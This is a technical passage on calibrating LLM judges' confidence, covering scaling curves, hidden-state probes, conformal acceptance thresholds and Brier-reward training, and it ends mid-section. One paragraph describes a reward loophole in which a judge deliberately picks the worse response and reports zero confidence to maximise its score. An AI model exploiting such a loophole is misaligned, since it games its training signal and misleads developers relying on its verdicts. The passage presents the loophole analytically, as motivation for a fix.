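Stated confidence often saturates, meaning that most values fall near a few numbers, usually high ones. If a judge outputs 95% for almost every pair, its stated confidence does little to help a developer decide which verdicts to check.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, trace part of the problem to suggestibility, a model's tendency to believe a claim more because the claim is in its prompt. A model that knows nothing about an actor might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Their method has the model generate alternative answers, asks for its confidence in each one separately, and divides by the total:

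normalised confidence = confidence in the answer / max(1, total confidence in all the answers)

A separate model gives less weight to alternatives that repeat each other or don't contradict the original answer. The final score averages the normalised confidence with the share of sampled answers that agree. Compared with the best competing method, this method reduced ECE by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on a harder set of factual questions. These results include both confidence written as a number and confidence read from the probability of the word "Yes" when the researchers asked the model whether an answer was correct.

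Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested the method on factual questions and biographies, not on pairwise judges. A judge wouldn't need to generate alternatives, since there are only two possible verdicts. If it gave 0.9 to "A is better" in one conversation and 0.6 to "B is better" in another, the total would be 1.5 and the normalised confidence in A would be 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. But normalisation corrects only inconsistent numbers. A judge that overlooks a division by zero might give the wrong proof 0.95 and the correct one 0.05. These already add to 1, so normalising would not change them.

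Another approach gives the model practice at stating its confidence. In *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the model answers 50 questions, states its confidence in each answer, and receives points according to a strictly proper scoring rule. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a correct answer earns only 60 and a wrong one loses 187. The researchers then put a record of the game in the prompt for each new question and tell the model to reason step by step.

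Average ECE across four models and three datasets fell from 0.311 to 0.130. Reasoning alone reduced it to 0.166, largely by making the answers more accurate, while the game alone reduced it only to 0.279. The datasets covered academic questions, trivia and grade-school mathematics, so this method also hasn't been tested on judges.

Jung and colleagues tested an alternative to asking the judge for a number. They gave the judge examples of one person's preferences, read its label probabilities, repeated this for five people, and averaged the results. This reduced GPT-4 Turbo's ECE on AlpacaEval to 0.095. With random labels in place of real preferences, the ECE was 0.113, so most of the improvement didn't depend on what the annotators preferred. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) reports that with Llama 3 8B on Chatbot Arena, agreement with humans did not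 rise steadily with this kind of confidence.

### Which pairs are doubtful?

Stated confidence that is too high on average can still help to separate correct verdicts from wrong ones. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence separates them no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct verdict has higher confidence than every wrong one.

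By this measure, stated confidence contained very little information in the experiments by Jung and colleagues. GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.550 on AlpacaEval and 0.548 on TL;DR, compared with 0.642 and 0.731 for its label probabilities. The label probabilities were much better at identifying doubtful verdicts, even though the two methods had almost the same ECE. On AlpacaEval, the stated confidence of the two weaker judges did about as well as chance, with AUROCs of 0.505 and 0.490.

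The stated probabilities in Landesberg's test look more useful than the token readings. A won 12% of the pairs in the lowest bin and 76% in the highest, compared with 31% and 61% for the token readings. The judge could therefore separate many clear cases in a single call, but its mid-scale numbers did not rank the pairs reliably.

In a separate experiment on 500 prompts, Landesberg asked a judge to score individual responses and give a 95% interval for each score. The intervals were too narrow, containing the reference score only 74% of the time. But their width correlated at 0.26 with how much a developer would gain by consulting the reference scores instead of relying on the judge's choice. The spread of five repeated scores had the same correlation, so asking for an interval was about as useful as sampling five times.

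Even a well-ordered confidence score doesn't show whether the judge is unsure because people disagree or because it hasn't worked out the answer.

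## Can a fixed judge be corrected after the fact?

A developer who cannot retrain a judge can still correct its numbers. The simplest repair is to collect pairs with known outcomes and fit a curve that converts the judge's raw score into a probability. The raw score s may be a stated confidence, a verdict-token probability or a vote share. A common choice, known as Platt scaling, is

p = sigmoid(a × logit(s) + b), where logit(s) = log(s / (1 − s))

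The developer picks the a and b that give the best logarithmic or Brier score on the labelled pairs. Setting b to zero gives temperature scaling, with a temperature of 1/a. In that case, an a between 0 and 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, which helps when the judge is overconfident, and an a above 1 moves them away from 0.5.

### A worked example

Take the judge introduced earlier, which was right on 72 of 100 verdicts at 90% confidence and on 60 of 100 at 60%. The curve has to turn 0.9 into 0.72 and leave 0.6 where it is. The logits of 0.9 and 0.72 are 2.197 and 0.944, and the logit of 0.6 is 0.405, so

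a = (0.944 − 0.405) / (2.197 − 0.405) = 0.30

b = 0.405 − 0.30 × 0.405 = 0.28

The curve converts a later stated confidence of 80% to 0.67 and one of 95% to 0.76. On the original 200 pairs, ECE falls from 0.09 to zero, while every verdict stays the same. The zero is weak evidence that the correction works, because a curve with two free parameters can always fit two groups exactly. A rate of 72 in 100 also has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points, so the developer should check the corrected numbers on fresh pairs.

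When s is the probability that the first response is better, b can also remove an order effect. For the judge that added 1.5 to the score of whichever response came first, setting a = 1 and b = −1.5 recovers the unbiased probability of 0.88, which averaging over both orders failed to do. The correction is exact only if the order effect is equally strong on every pair.

### Where rescaling stops working

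The curve's only input is s, so it assigns the same probability to any two pairs with the same score. Suppose a judge votes ten to nothing on 200 pairs. Half are arithmetic problems, where its verdict is right 98% of the time, and half are chat responses, where it is right 60% of the time. A vote share of 1 has an infinite logit, so the developer would first replace it with, for example, 11/12. The best single probability for all 200 pairs is 0.79. This is calibrated overall and has a Brier score of 0.166, but assigning 0.98 to the arithmetic pairs and 0.60 to the chat pairs would lower the score to 0.130. The same problem occurs when a judge states 95% confidence in nearly every verdict.

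Rescaling also can't improve how the scores rank the verdicts. As long as a is positive, a higher score always gives a higher probability, so the AUROC stays the same. Radharapu and colleagues tested seven judges on JudgeBench and found that temperature scaling changed the AUROC of the judges' token probabilities by less than 1.5 percentage points. For four of the judges, the AUROC was close to chance, between 0.46 and 0.52, both before and after scaling.

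A correction can separate pairs with equal scores only if it has more information about each pair. The vote-count model of Dadkhahi and colleagues adds the share of ties. A developer who can run the judge on their own hardware can also use its hidden state, the long list of numbers the model computes at each token, which contains much more information.

### Training a probe on the hidden state

Radharapu and colleagues, who work at Meta, trained linear probes to predict whether a verdict is correct. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a fitted weight and adds up the results:

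p = w · h + c, cut off at 0 and 1

Here h is the last token's hidden state in one of the model's middle layers, and w and c are the fitted weights and constant. The researchers left the judge unchanged and fitted each probe by minimising the Brier score on 4,000 labelled pairs from PPE, half with human votes and half with checkable answers. They also told the judge to express any doubts in its reasoning, so that the hidden state might reflect them.

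The probe estimates the chance that a particular verdict is correct, given its reasoning trace. It does not estimate q, the chance that the judge would choose A across all its traces. On the human votes, a verdict is correct if it matches the recorded vote, so a calibrated probe's output would match the rate at which people agree with similar verdicts. A developer can convert that output into a preference probability for A.

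The study covers eight judges. Six are dense models, which use all their weights for every token. These are Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Qwen 32B, plus a J1 version of each, trained for judging. The other two, Llama Scout and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, use only some of their weights for each token. The Llama judges named a winner, the Qwen judges gave each response a score out of ten, and gpt-oss-20b chose from five grades of preference.

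The researchers compared the probe with a confidence score from 0 to 100, which the judge stated after its verdict, and with the vote share over ten samples at a temperature of 0.7. The probe needs one run of the judge, so it uses about a tenth as much compute as the votes.

### The Kuiper statistic

Radharapu and colleagues rely mainly on the Kuiper statistic, which measures calibration without sorting predictions into bins. It starts by ordering the verdicts from the lowest confidence to the highest, and then keeps a running total of the gaps between outcome and confidence:

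C_k = (1/n) × Σ (R_j − S_j) × W_j, summed over the first k verdicts

Kuiper = highest value of C_k − lowest value of C_k, starting from C_0 = 0

S_j is the confidence in verdict j, and R_j is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The researchers set the weight W_j equal to S_j so that errors at high confidence count more. The running total falls where the judge is overconfident and rises where it is underconfident. The statistic is the largest total error over any unbroken range of confidence, and lower is better.

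For the judge in the worked example, the verdicts at 60% confidence leave the total at about zero. The verdicts at 90% then change it by 0.5 × (0.72 − 0.90) × 0.9 = −0.081, so the statistic is about 0.08, close to the ECE of 0.09. The two measures differ more when a judge errs in both directions. For example, a judge that is overconfident by 0.1 on the less confident half of its verdicts and underconfident by 0.1 on the other half has an ECE of 0.10 but an unweighted Kuiper statistic of only 0.05.

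The Kuiper statistic shares the main weakness of ECE. On a large sample, it is close to zero for a judge that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every verdict.

### What the probes achieved

These are the Kuiper statistics for two of the judges. The probes had seen neither JudgeBench nor RewardBench in training.

| Judge and test set | Stated confidence | Vote share | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
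| Llama 70B, PPE checkable answers | 0.135 | 0.211 | 0.017 |
| Llama 70B, PPE human votes | 0.123 | 0.231 | 0.040 |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.152 | 0.231 | 0.062 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.065 |
| Qwen 32B, PPE checkable answers | 0.107 | 0.132 | 0.020 |
| Qwen 32B, PPE human votes | 0.196 | 0.048 | 0.066 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.103 | 0.205 | 0.055 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.092 |

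For both Llama 70B and Qwen 32B, the probe had the lowest error on the checkable answers and on JudgeBench, but the highest on RewardBench. On the human votes, it had the lowest error for Llama 70B, but the vote share did slightly better for Qwen 32B. The probe's results were weaker for gpt-oss-20b, with an ECE of 0.119 on the checkable answers, against 0.098 for the vote share.

Neither stated confidence nor voting was consistently better than the other. On the human votes, stated confidence had about half the error of the vote share for Llama 70B but four times the error for Qwen 32B, and the J1 versions followed the same pattern. On the checkable answers, stated confidence was better for both judges, though the original Llama 8B did slightly better with votes on both parts of PPE. The difference between the Llama and Qwen judges may not be due to model family, because the Llama judges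 named winners and the Qwen judges gave scores.

The direction of the error also differed. On JudgeBench, the votes of Llama 70B's J1 version were overconfident, while those of Qwen 32B were underconfident. Qwen's underconfidence was extreme on the mathematics pairs in PPE, where it was right about 96% of the time but its vote share had an ECE of 0.295. A correction fitted to Llama's votes would pull probabilities towards 0.5 and make Qwen's calibration worse, so each judge and output format needs its own correction curve.

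Using more than ten votes did not solve the problem. Radharapu and colleagues report that judges tended to become overconfident as the number of runs increased. This is odd because the winning response's expected share of the votes falls as votes are added, and the paper does not explain it.

### How much of the gain comes from labels?

The comparison favours the probe. Radharapu and colleagues trained it on 4,000 labelled pairs but tested stated confidence and votes without correction. They tuned the prompts, the number of samples and the temperature for these methods, but they don't describe fitting a curve to labels. Even the two-parameter curve could have removed much of the overconfidence, so the results don't show how much the hidden state adds.

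The probe may add little for Llama 70B on PPE. This judge was right on 66.0% of the human votes and an average of 65.4% of the checkable pairs across the five tasks. If the tasks are of similar size, reporting a confidence of 0.66 for every verdict would give an ECE of about 0.01 on either part. The probe's ECE was higher, at 0.047 on the human votes and 0.025 on the checkable pairs.

The results for Qwen 32B are more impressive. Its accuracy on the checkable tasks ranged from 67% in coding to 96% in mathematics, so a probe that always gave the same probability would be off by at least 0.14 on one of them. Because the probe's ECE was below 0.07 on all five tasks, it must have given higher probabilities on the tasks where Qwen was more often right.

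Distinguishing correct from incorrect verdicts within a test set proved harder. On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC was 0.712 for Qwen 32B, compared with 0.692 for stated confidence. For Llama 70B the two were almost identical, at 0.581 and 0.580, although the probe cut the Kuiper statistic from 0.152 to 0.062. A simple rescaling could have improved calibration in the same way without changing the ranking. A missing experiment would test this by fitting the curve to stated confidence and vote shares with the same 4,000 labels, then comparing Brier scores.

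### Why stated confidence looks calibrated on RewardBench

RewardBench is easy for these judges, so a judge that is always confident is usually right there. The J1 version of Llama 8B is the clearest example. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.263 on JudgeBench, where its accuracy was 55%, and 0.007 on RewardBench, where its accuracy was 84%. If it was overconfident at every level on JudgeBench, its average confidence there was 0.549 + 0.263 = 0.81, compared with about 0.84 on RewardBench. The lower ECE would then come mostly from the rise of about 30 points in accuracy, since confidence rose by only about 3 points.

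The probe made the opposite error, and its probabilities on RewardBench were too low, with an ECE of 0.190. It had been trained on PPE pairs, on which the same judge was right only about 60% of the time. The probe still adjusted somewhat to easier pairs. Llama 70B was right on 89% of RewardBench, so the probe's ECE of 0.067 for that judge means that its average confidence was at least 0.82, far above the judge's accuracy on PPE.

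The choice of training loss involved a similar trade-off. On RewardBench, Llama 70B's probe had an ECE of 0.065 when trained with cross-entropy, a logarithmic score, and 0.120 when trained with the Brier score in the same experiment. On the checkable answers in PPE, cross-entropy did much worse, with an ECE of 0.150 against 0.037 for the Brier score. Both losses are strictly proper, but neither produced a probe that was well calibrated on both test sets.

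Radharapu and colleagues argue that cautious probabilities are desirable in fields such as medicine and law, where accepting a wrong verdict is harmful. The probe gave high confidence to fewer verdicts than the judge did, but those verdicts were more accurate. Their argument is good when a person will review the doubtful cases, but it doesn't help a developer who wants training labels, because 0.75 is the wrong label for verdicts that are right 90% of the time.

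### Limiting the error rate among accepted verdicts

Some developers only need to know which of the judge's verdicts are probably right, so that they can use those and send the remaining pairs to a person. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) proposes a rule for choosing which verdicts to accept so that no more than a chosen share, α, of the accepted verdicts are wrong.

The judge first compares the pair in both orders without writing any reasoning, so that its verdict-token probabilities are readable. The method averages the two probabilities that A is better and computes the entropy of the average:

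p̄ = (p_original + p_swapped) / 2

s = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]

Entropy is highest, at 0.69, when the average p̄ is 0.5, and falls to zero as p̄ approaches 0 or 1. An average of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.20. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the average is 0.65 and the entropy is also 0.65, so a strong order effect makes the system less likely to accept the verdict.

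The developer then needs a threshold for s. The method tries thresholds on a set of labelled pairs and keeps the highest one that satisfies

errors among accepted verdicts + 1 ≤ α × number of accepted verdicts

With α = 0.10, a threshold that accepts 200 of the labelled pairs may include at most 19 errors. The extra 1 allows for the new pair, whose outcome is unknown. If no threshold meets the condition, the system accepts nothing. This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use labelled examples to set thresholds without assuming that the model's probabilities are correct.

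The method assumes that the labelled pairs and the new pairs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. This holds when both sets are drawn at random from one stream of user requests, but not when the labelled pairs come from last year's mathematics problems and the new pairs come from this year's chat requests.

Badshah and colleagues tested the rule on 2,000 pairs each from MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, using half of each set to choose the threshold and half to test it. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits. At α = 0.10, the average error rate among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and test set. Without the rule, it ranged from 12.0% to 26.9%. The share of verdicts that the system accepted varied widely:

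| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25% | 59% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50% | 89% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50% | 98% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 94% | 58% |

At a stricter target of α = 0.05, the system accepted only 1.8% of Qwen2.5 7B's verdicts on MT-Bench. The error rates are also averages over splits. Because the average was so close to the 10% target, the error rate probably exceeded that target in many individual splits. This matters because a developer normally has only one set of labels.

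The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the paper claims. With exchangeable pairs, the expected number of accepted errors divided by the expected number of accepted verdicts is supposed to be at most α for any entropy score. But suppose a judge is wrong on 25% of pairs at every level of entropy, and α is 0.10. About 6% of the time (0.75^10), the judge will be right on all ten labelled pairs with the lowest entropy, and the rule will then accept some new verdicts. Because errors are unrelated to entropy here, 25% of those verdicts will be wrong, so the ratio is 0.25. The proof fails because it treats a threshold chosen from the labelled pairs alone as if it had been chosen using the new pair too. In the experiments, the average error rates stayed on target because low entropy did go with fewer errors.

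### Why an error limit is not a probability

Even a valid limit on the error rate would apply to the accepted verdicts as a group. Suppose the system accepts 200 verdicts, and 2% of the 100 with the lowest entropy are wrong, as are 18% of the 100 nearest the threshold. The overall error rate is 10%, so the system meets its target. But if we gave each accepted verdict a probability of 0.9, we would be 0.08 too low on half of them and 0.08 too high on the other half. The rejected verdicts receive no probability, although they include the close pairs on which a soft label would differ most from a hard one.

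The threshold depends on how well entropy ranks the verdicts, so it can work even when the underlying probabilities are badly calibrated. On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5 14B's stated confidence had a lower ECE than its order-averaged confidence (0.114 versus 0.174), but its AUROC was 0.450, slightly worse than chance. The order-averaged confidence had an AUROC of 0.777, so it was much better for choosing which verdicts to accept.

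### Combining judges without human labels

Labels are expensive, so Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, tried to estimate the reliability of several judges from their comparisons alone. Their model, BT-σ, extends the Bradley-Terry formula with one number for each judge:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = sigmoid((r_i − r_j) / σ_k)

Here r_i and r_j are the quality scores of two responses, and these scores are the same for all judges. A judge with a small σ_k separates good responses from bad ones sharply and consistently, while a large σ_k pulls its expected probabilities towards 0.5. The method finds the scores and σ values that best reproduce the judges' order-averaged probabilities. It needs many comparisons among the same responses, such as all pairings of 16 summaries of one article.

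With eight open models as judges, BT-σ's rankings of summaries had an average correlation of 0.505 with human scores, compared with 0.494 when every judge had equal weight. It also did slightly better than temperature scaling, even though Qian and colleagues fitted the temperatures to human labels from the test data.

These results concern rankings, and BT-σ cannot establish that a probability is calibrated. Doubling every quality score and every σ leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a judge's σ only has meaning relative to those of the other judges. The model is also fitted to the judges' own probabilities, so if all eight judges gave 0.95 where people split 70 to 30, it could not detect the error. It also cannot detect a bias that most judges share, such as a preference for longer responses, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. In their summary experiment, a judge's estimated reliability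 correlated at 0.90 with how rarely it contradicted itself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and at 0.72 with its agreement with people.

### When the pairs change

To match a judge's numbers to human preferences or correct answers, a developer needs labels from the kind of pairs the judge will be used on. The curve from the worked example turns a stated 90% into 0.72. If the developer then uses the judge on easier pairs, where verdicts with a stated confidence of 90% are right 90% of the time, the corrected probability is 0.18 too low and the judge's original number was right.

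Hidden-state probes can also lose their ability to rank answers. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) tested three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, which solved mathematics problems and then judged whether their own answers were correct. The researchers trained probes on the models' internal activations, using correctness labels. When the training and test problems came from the same dataset, reviewing the 5% of answers with the lowest probe scores caught more of the errors than reviewing the 5% with the lowest verdict-token scores, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points of all errors.

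Gulati and Wunder then trained probes on grade-school problems and tested them on competition problems, and the reverse. The AUROC was lower than that of a probe trained on the target dataset in all six cases, by between 0.04 and 0.27. In five of the six, the judge's own verdict-token score, which needs no labels, did better than the transferred probe. The worst case was Llama 3.1 8B on competition problems:

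| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on competition problems | 0.865 |
| Simple features, trained on grade-school problems | 0.771 |
| Judge's verdict-token score | 0.696 |
| Probe trained on grade-school problems | 0.595 |

The simple features were seven surface properties of the answer, such as its length and number of digits. The numerical precision of the models and the maximum answer length also changed between the two datasets, so the drop may not be due to the problems alone. These models checked single answers rather than comparing pairs, but a pairwise probe also relies on a learned link between hidden states and errors.

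Changing the judge can break the correction too. Radharapu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each judge and warn that fine-tuning a judge may make its probe obsolete. Even if the judge stays fixed, the policy's responses change during reinforcement learning, so labels collected on its early responses may no longer describe the pairs the judge compares later.

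## Can a judge be trained to report calibrated probabilities?

A developer who controls a judge's training can reward it for reporting calibrated probabilities, instead of correcting them afterwards. The usual reward, like J1's, depends only on whether the verdict is correct, so it does not train the judge to state a probability that matches how often it is right.

### Why rewarding correct verdicts is not enough

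Rewarding verdicts alone also makes the vote share less informative. Suppose a fraction p* of people prefer response A, each training label is one person's choice, and the judge picks A with probability q. Its expected reward is

q × p* + (1 − q) × (1 − p*) = (1 − p*) + q × (2p* − 1)

This is linear in q, so the best value of q is 0 or 1 unless people are evenly split. If p* = 0.7, a judge that matches people by choosing A 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.58, while one that always chooses A gets 0.70. Always choosing A is still best when p* = 0.51. A judge that maximised this reward would therefore cast all its votes the same way on nearly every pair, and its vote share would not distinguish a narrow majority of people from a large one.

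The same problem arises if the judge reports a probability p and earns more the closer p is to the label. Let y be 1 if the label is A and 0 if it is B. The reward 1 − |p − y| has the expected value (1 − p*) + p × (2p* − 1), which is the same straight line with p in place of q. The judge would again do best by reporting 0 or 1.

### How the Brier reward works

Squaring the distance solves this problem. The Brier reward is

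R = 1 − (p − y)²

The label favours A with probability p* and B with probability 1 − p*, so the expected reward is

E[R] = 1 − p*(1 − p)² − (1 − p*)p² = 1 − p*(1 − p*) − (p − p*)²

The judge controls only the last term, which is zero when p = p* and lowers the reward everywhere else.

Li and colleagues prove this result for judges that write their probabilities as text. Random variation in the number also lowers the reward, so the ideal judge would report the same number on every run, even if its reasoning differed. One run would then be enough to get the probability. An answer without a readable probability gets a reward of 0, the same as complete confidence in the wrong response.

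The judge has to report the probability that a particular response is better. If it instead picks a verdict and states its confidence in that verdict, the Brier reward has a loophole: a judge that deliberately chooses the worse response and reports a confidence of 0 earns the maximum reward. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) test RLCR, which closes the loophole by adding a reward for correctness. If a verdict is correct with probability c and the judge reports c, its expected reward is c − c(1 − c) = c², so choosing the likelier verdict always gives a higher expected reward.

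### Learning a share from single labels

The derivation needs only one label per pair. On any one pair, a report of 0 or 1 that matches the label gets the highest reward, but the judge can't see the label. Suppose it is trained on 100 similar pairs, each labelled by one person, and 70 of the labels favour A. Reporting 0.7 every time earns a total reward of 79, while reporting 1 every time earns 70. The judge can learn that 70% share because the same weights produce its reports on all the pairs.

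This works only if the judge doesn't memorise individual labels, which is a greater risk when it sees the same pairs many times. The judge also can't learn to report different probabilities for pairs it can't tell apart. If half of such pairs have a p* of 0.9 and the other half have 0.5, its best report is 0.7 for all of them, which is calibrated but wrong about every pair.

The training algorithm can also undo the effect of the reward. Li and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of outputs for each pair (32 in their case) and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Standard GRPO also divides each output's difference from the average reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

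For example, suppose p* = 0.7 and the judge's reports vary slightly around 0.8. When the label favours A, raising the report by a small amount d increases the reward by about 0.4d. When the label favours B, the same change reduces the reward by about 1.6d. The average change is 0.7 × 0.4d − 0.3 × 1.6d = −0.2d, so training moves the report down towards 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two effects equally large. The labels for A then outweigh the labels for B by 0.7 to 0.3, and training moves the report up towards 1.

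Li and colleagues don't give the formula they used for this step, so their judges may not have had this problem. But it is a known risk. According to the title of a 2025 paper by Bereket and Leskovec, which Fan and colleagues cite, GRPO causes overconfidence when outcomes are random.

### Two ways to spend 50,000 labels

Li and colleagues trained two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to compare two ways of using the same number of labels on pairs from the JudgeLM corpus.

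Supervised training used ten labels for each of 5,000 prompts, and the judge learned to write their average. If seven of the ten labels favoured a response, the target text was 0.7. In one version, the judge also learned to write reasoning traces, which Gemini 2.5 Flash had written after seeing the average. The supervised loss compares text token by token, so when the target is 0.7, it does not treat 0.8 as a smaller error than 0.1.

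For reinforcement learning, they collected one label on each of 50,000 prompts and trained the judge with either the Brier reward or a logarithmic reward. The logarithmic reward is the log of the probability the judge gave to the label. They limited the probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 so that one mistake couldn't produce an infinite penalty. In both kinds of training, they also included every pair in the opposite order with its label reversed.

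These are the results for Gemma-2-9B on 1,000 new prompts from the same corpus, each with ten labels:

| Method | Squared error against label share | Agreement with majority | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability after reasoning | 0.107 | 78.9% | 0.087 | 0.145 |
| Share of 10 votes | 0.125 | 78.5% | 0.140 | 0.155 |
| Share of 30 votes | 0.122 | 79.2% | 0.137 | 0.151 |
| Verdict-token probability | 0.116 | 80.7% | 0.129 | 0.142 |
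| Verdict-token probability, temperature scaled | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.122 |
| Supervised training | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.126 |
| Supervised training with reasoning | 0.103 | 82.1% | 0.111 | 0.133 |
| Logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 85.5% | 0.114 | 0.117 |
| Brier reward | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.095 |

The Brier reward gave the best result on every measure except ECE. Li and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic reward did worse because its heavy penalties for confident mistakes make training unstable.

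They attribute the advantage over supervised training to the larger variety of prompts. The main comparison can't establish this on its own, because it changes both the training method and the data. But they also trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, and it did worse than with 50,000 prompts with one label each. For this reward at least, adding prompts helped more than adding labels per prompt.

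Training also reduced order effects. After training with the Brier reward, Gemma's verdict stayed consistent when the responses were swapped on 89% of pairs, compared with 81% for the untrained model when it reasoned and stated a probability. The average symmetry deviation fell from 0.17 to 0.10. Training on both orders probably helped, but it was not enough by itself, because the supervised judge that reasoned was consistent on only 78% of pairs.

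### Why temperature scaling has a lower ECE but a worse Brier score

The Brier-trained judge had a slightly higher ECE than temperature scaling (0.088 against 0.083) but a much better Brier score (0.095 against 0.122). The untrained Gemma also had a marginally lower ECE than the Brier-trained judge when it reasoned and stated a probability.

This is possible because the Brier score also reflects how well the judge predicts the outcomes. Temperature scaling changes no verdicts, so agreement with the majority stayed at 80.7%, while training raised it to 87.1%. If the calibration gaps were the same in every bin, miscalibration would add about 0.007 to the temperature-scaled judge's Brier score and 0.008 to the trained judge's. Nearly all of the 0.028 difference between their scores would then come from the trained judge's better predictions.

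Another problem with ECE and the Brier score here is that Li and colleagues calculated them from the majority label in each set of ten, leaving out the ties. As Baan and colleagues warned, using majority labels makes a judge that reports the true shares look underconfident. The squared error in the table is a better test because it compares the judge's probability with the share of labels.

On that measure, the Brier reward improved on temperature scaling by only 9% for Gemma, from 0.084 to 0.076. Estimating the true share from ten labels can account for at most 0.025 of the squared error, so the typical (root mean square) error in the trained judge's probability was at least 0.23. With errors that large, it would be unwise to rely on the judge's estimate for an individual pair.

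Training outperformed temperature scaling more clearly for Qwen. The Brier reward lowered the squared error to 0.089 and the ECE to 0.102, compared with 0.117 and 0.153 for temperature scaling.

In four examples that Li and colleagues print, 100%, 90%, 70% and 50% of the labels favoured the second response, and the Brier-trained judges gave it probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.75. Three of these probabilities are too high, as we would expect if GRPO were pushing them towards 1, but four examples are too few to establish a pattern.

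### Whose preferences did the judges learn?

Gemini 2.5 Flash, simulating seven personas, supplied both the training labels and the main test labels. The personas included a technical specialist, a safety advocate and a person who prefers short answers. An "everyday user" persona had four times the weight of each of the other six, so it supplied about 40% of the labels. The target p* is therefore the preference share of a population that the researchers designed and one model simulated. If real users disagree more than the personas do, a judge that matches the personas will be overconfident about real users' preferences.

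The researchers tested the judges on human labels from PandaLM, a set of 1,000 pairs in which three experts labelled each pair. The Brier-trained Gemma agreed with the majority on 73.2% of pairs, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. Its verdicts were therefore useful on unfamiliar data, but agreement does not measure calibration. The researchers could have compared the reported probabilities with the individual votes, but they published only agreement and related measures of the verdicts.

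A smaller test gives limited evidence about calibration to human preferences. On 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, Gemma 1.0 had a win rate of 43.4% against Gemma 1.1 in human votes, while the closest prediction from any judge was 36.6%. If that prediction is the average of the judge's probabilities, the judge's ECE on these votes must be at least 0.068, because ECE is the weighted average of the absolute gaps in each bin, which can't be smaller than the overall gap.

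On JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct, the Brier-trained Gemma scored 46.6% and GPT-4o 50.9%. The judges compared each pair in both orders, so conflicting verdicts probably explain the scores below 50%. Li and colleagues conclude that their training did not compromise performance on objective tasks, but they don't report the untrained models' scores on this test or whether the probabilities were calibrated there.

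### Reading the confidence instead of sampling it

Fan and colleagues argue that writing the confidence as text causes problems that a better reward can't fix. They tested Qwen3-8B on mathematics and coding problems and found that its written confidences clustered at the same few values for correct and incorrect answers. This happened before training, after training for correctness alone, and after training with two methods that reward calibration.

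They measure the collapse with the effective number of values, 1 / Σ f², where f is the fraction of reports at each value. If half of the reports were 0.95, a quarter 0.90 and a quarter 1, the effective number would be 2.7. It stayed below ten for every model that wrote its confidence. One of the calibration-trained models gave its highest confidence to half of its coding answers, so a developer could not have used its confidence to pick out the best tenth.

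Their method, CREDO, replaces the written number with a reading from the model's output probabilities. The model writes its answer, then a short analysis of how confident it should be. At the next position, the method takes the probabilities of two reserved tokens, H for high and L for low, and calculates

c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

This resembles a verdict-token probability, but CREDO trains c to predict whether the answer is correct, by minimising (c − t)². The target t is the average of the answer's result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and the success rate among eight sampled answers to the same question. If five of the eight are right, a correct answer has a target of 0.81 and a wrong one 0.31. Including the success rate makes the targets less noisy but pulls c towards the question's average success rate, so c may not fully reflect the strength of a particular answer.

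Because c is calculated, not sampled, the training algorithm can compute exactly how each weight affects the error. With a written number, it can only compare the rewards of different samples. Reading c directly also avoids the problem with GRPO, because the size of the error (c − t) determines how far training moves the probability.

CREDO was still the best calibrated on unfamiliar problems. When the researchers trained models on code and tested them on mathematics, ECE was 0.335 after training for correctness alone, 0.170 with RLCR and 0.117 with CREDO. They also tried to improve the other models without retraining by averaging over the digits each model might have written. This ranked the answers better, but CREDO remained better calibrated.

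Fan and colleagues did not test pairwise judging. Their labels came from automatic checks of the answers, so there was no human disagreement to estimate. A judge could use the same method, but c would still depend on the judge's trace and so could change between runs. The success rate would also help less with preference labels. If all eight samples chose A and the pair had one human vote, they would all be scored right or all be scored wrong, so averaging their scores would not reduce the noise in that vote.

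### Training on the average over traces

Feng and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, include the variation between traces in the training objective. In their method, Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization, the model writes a reasoning trace about each response separately, and a second prompt then asks whether the response is good. The method reads the probability of "Yes" and repeats this for four traces per response. If m_A and m_B are the average probabilities for the two responses, then

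P(A over B) = m_A / (m_A + m_B)

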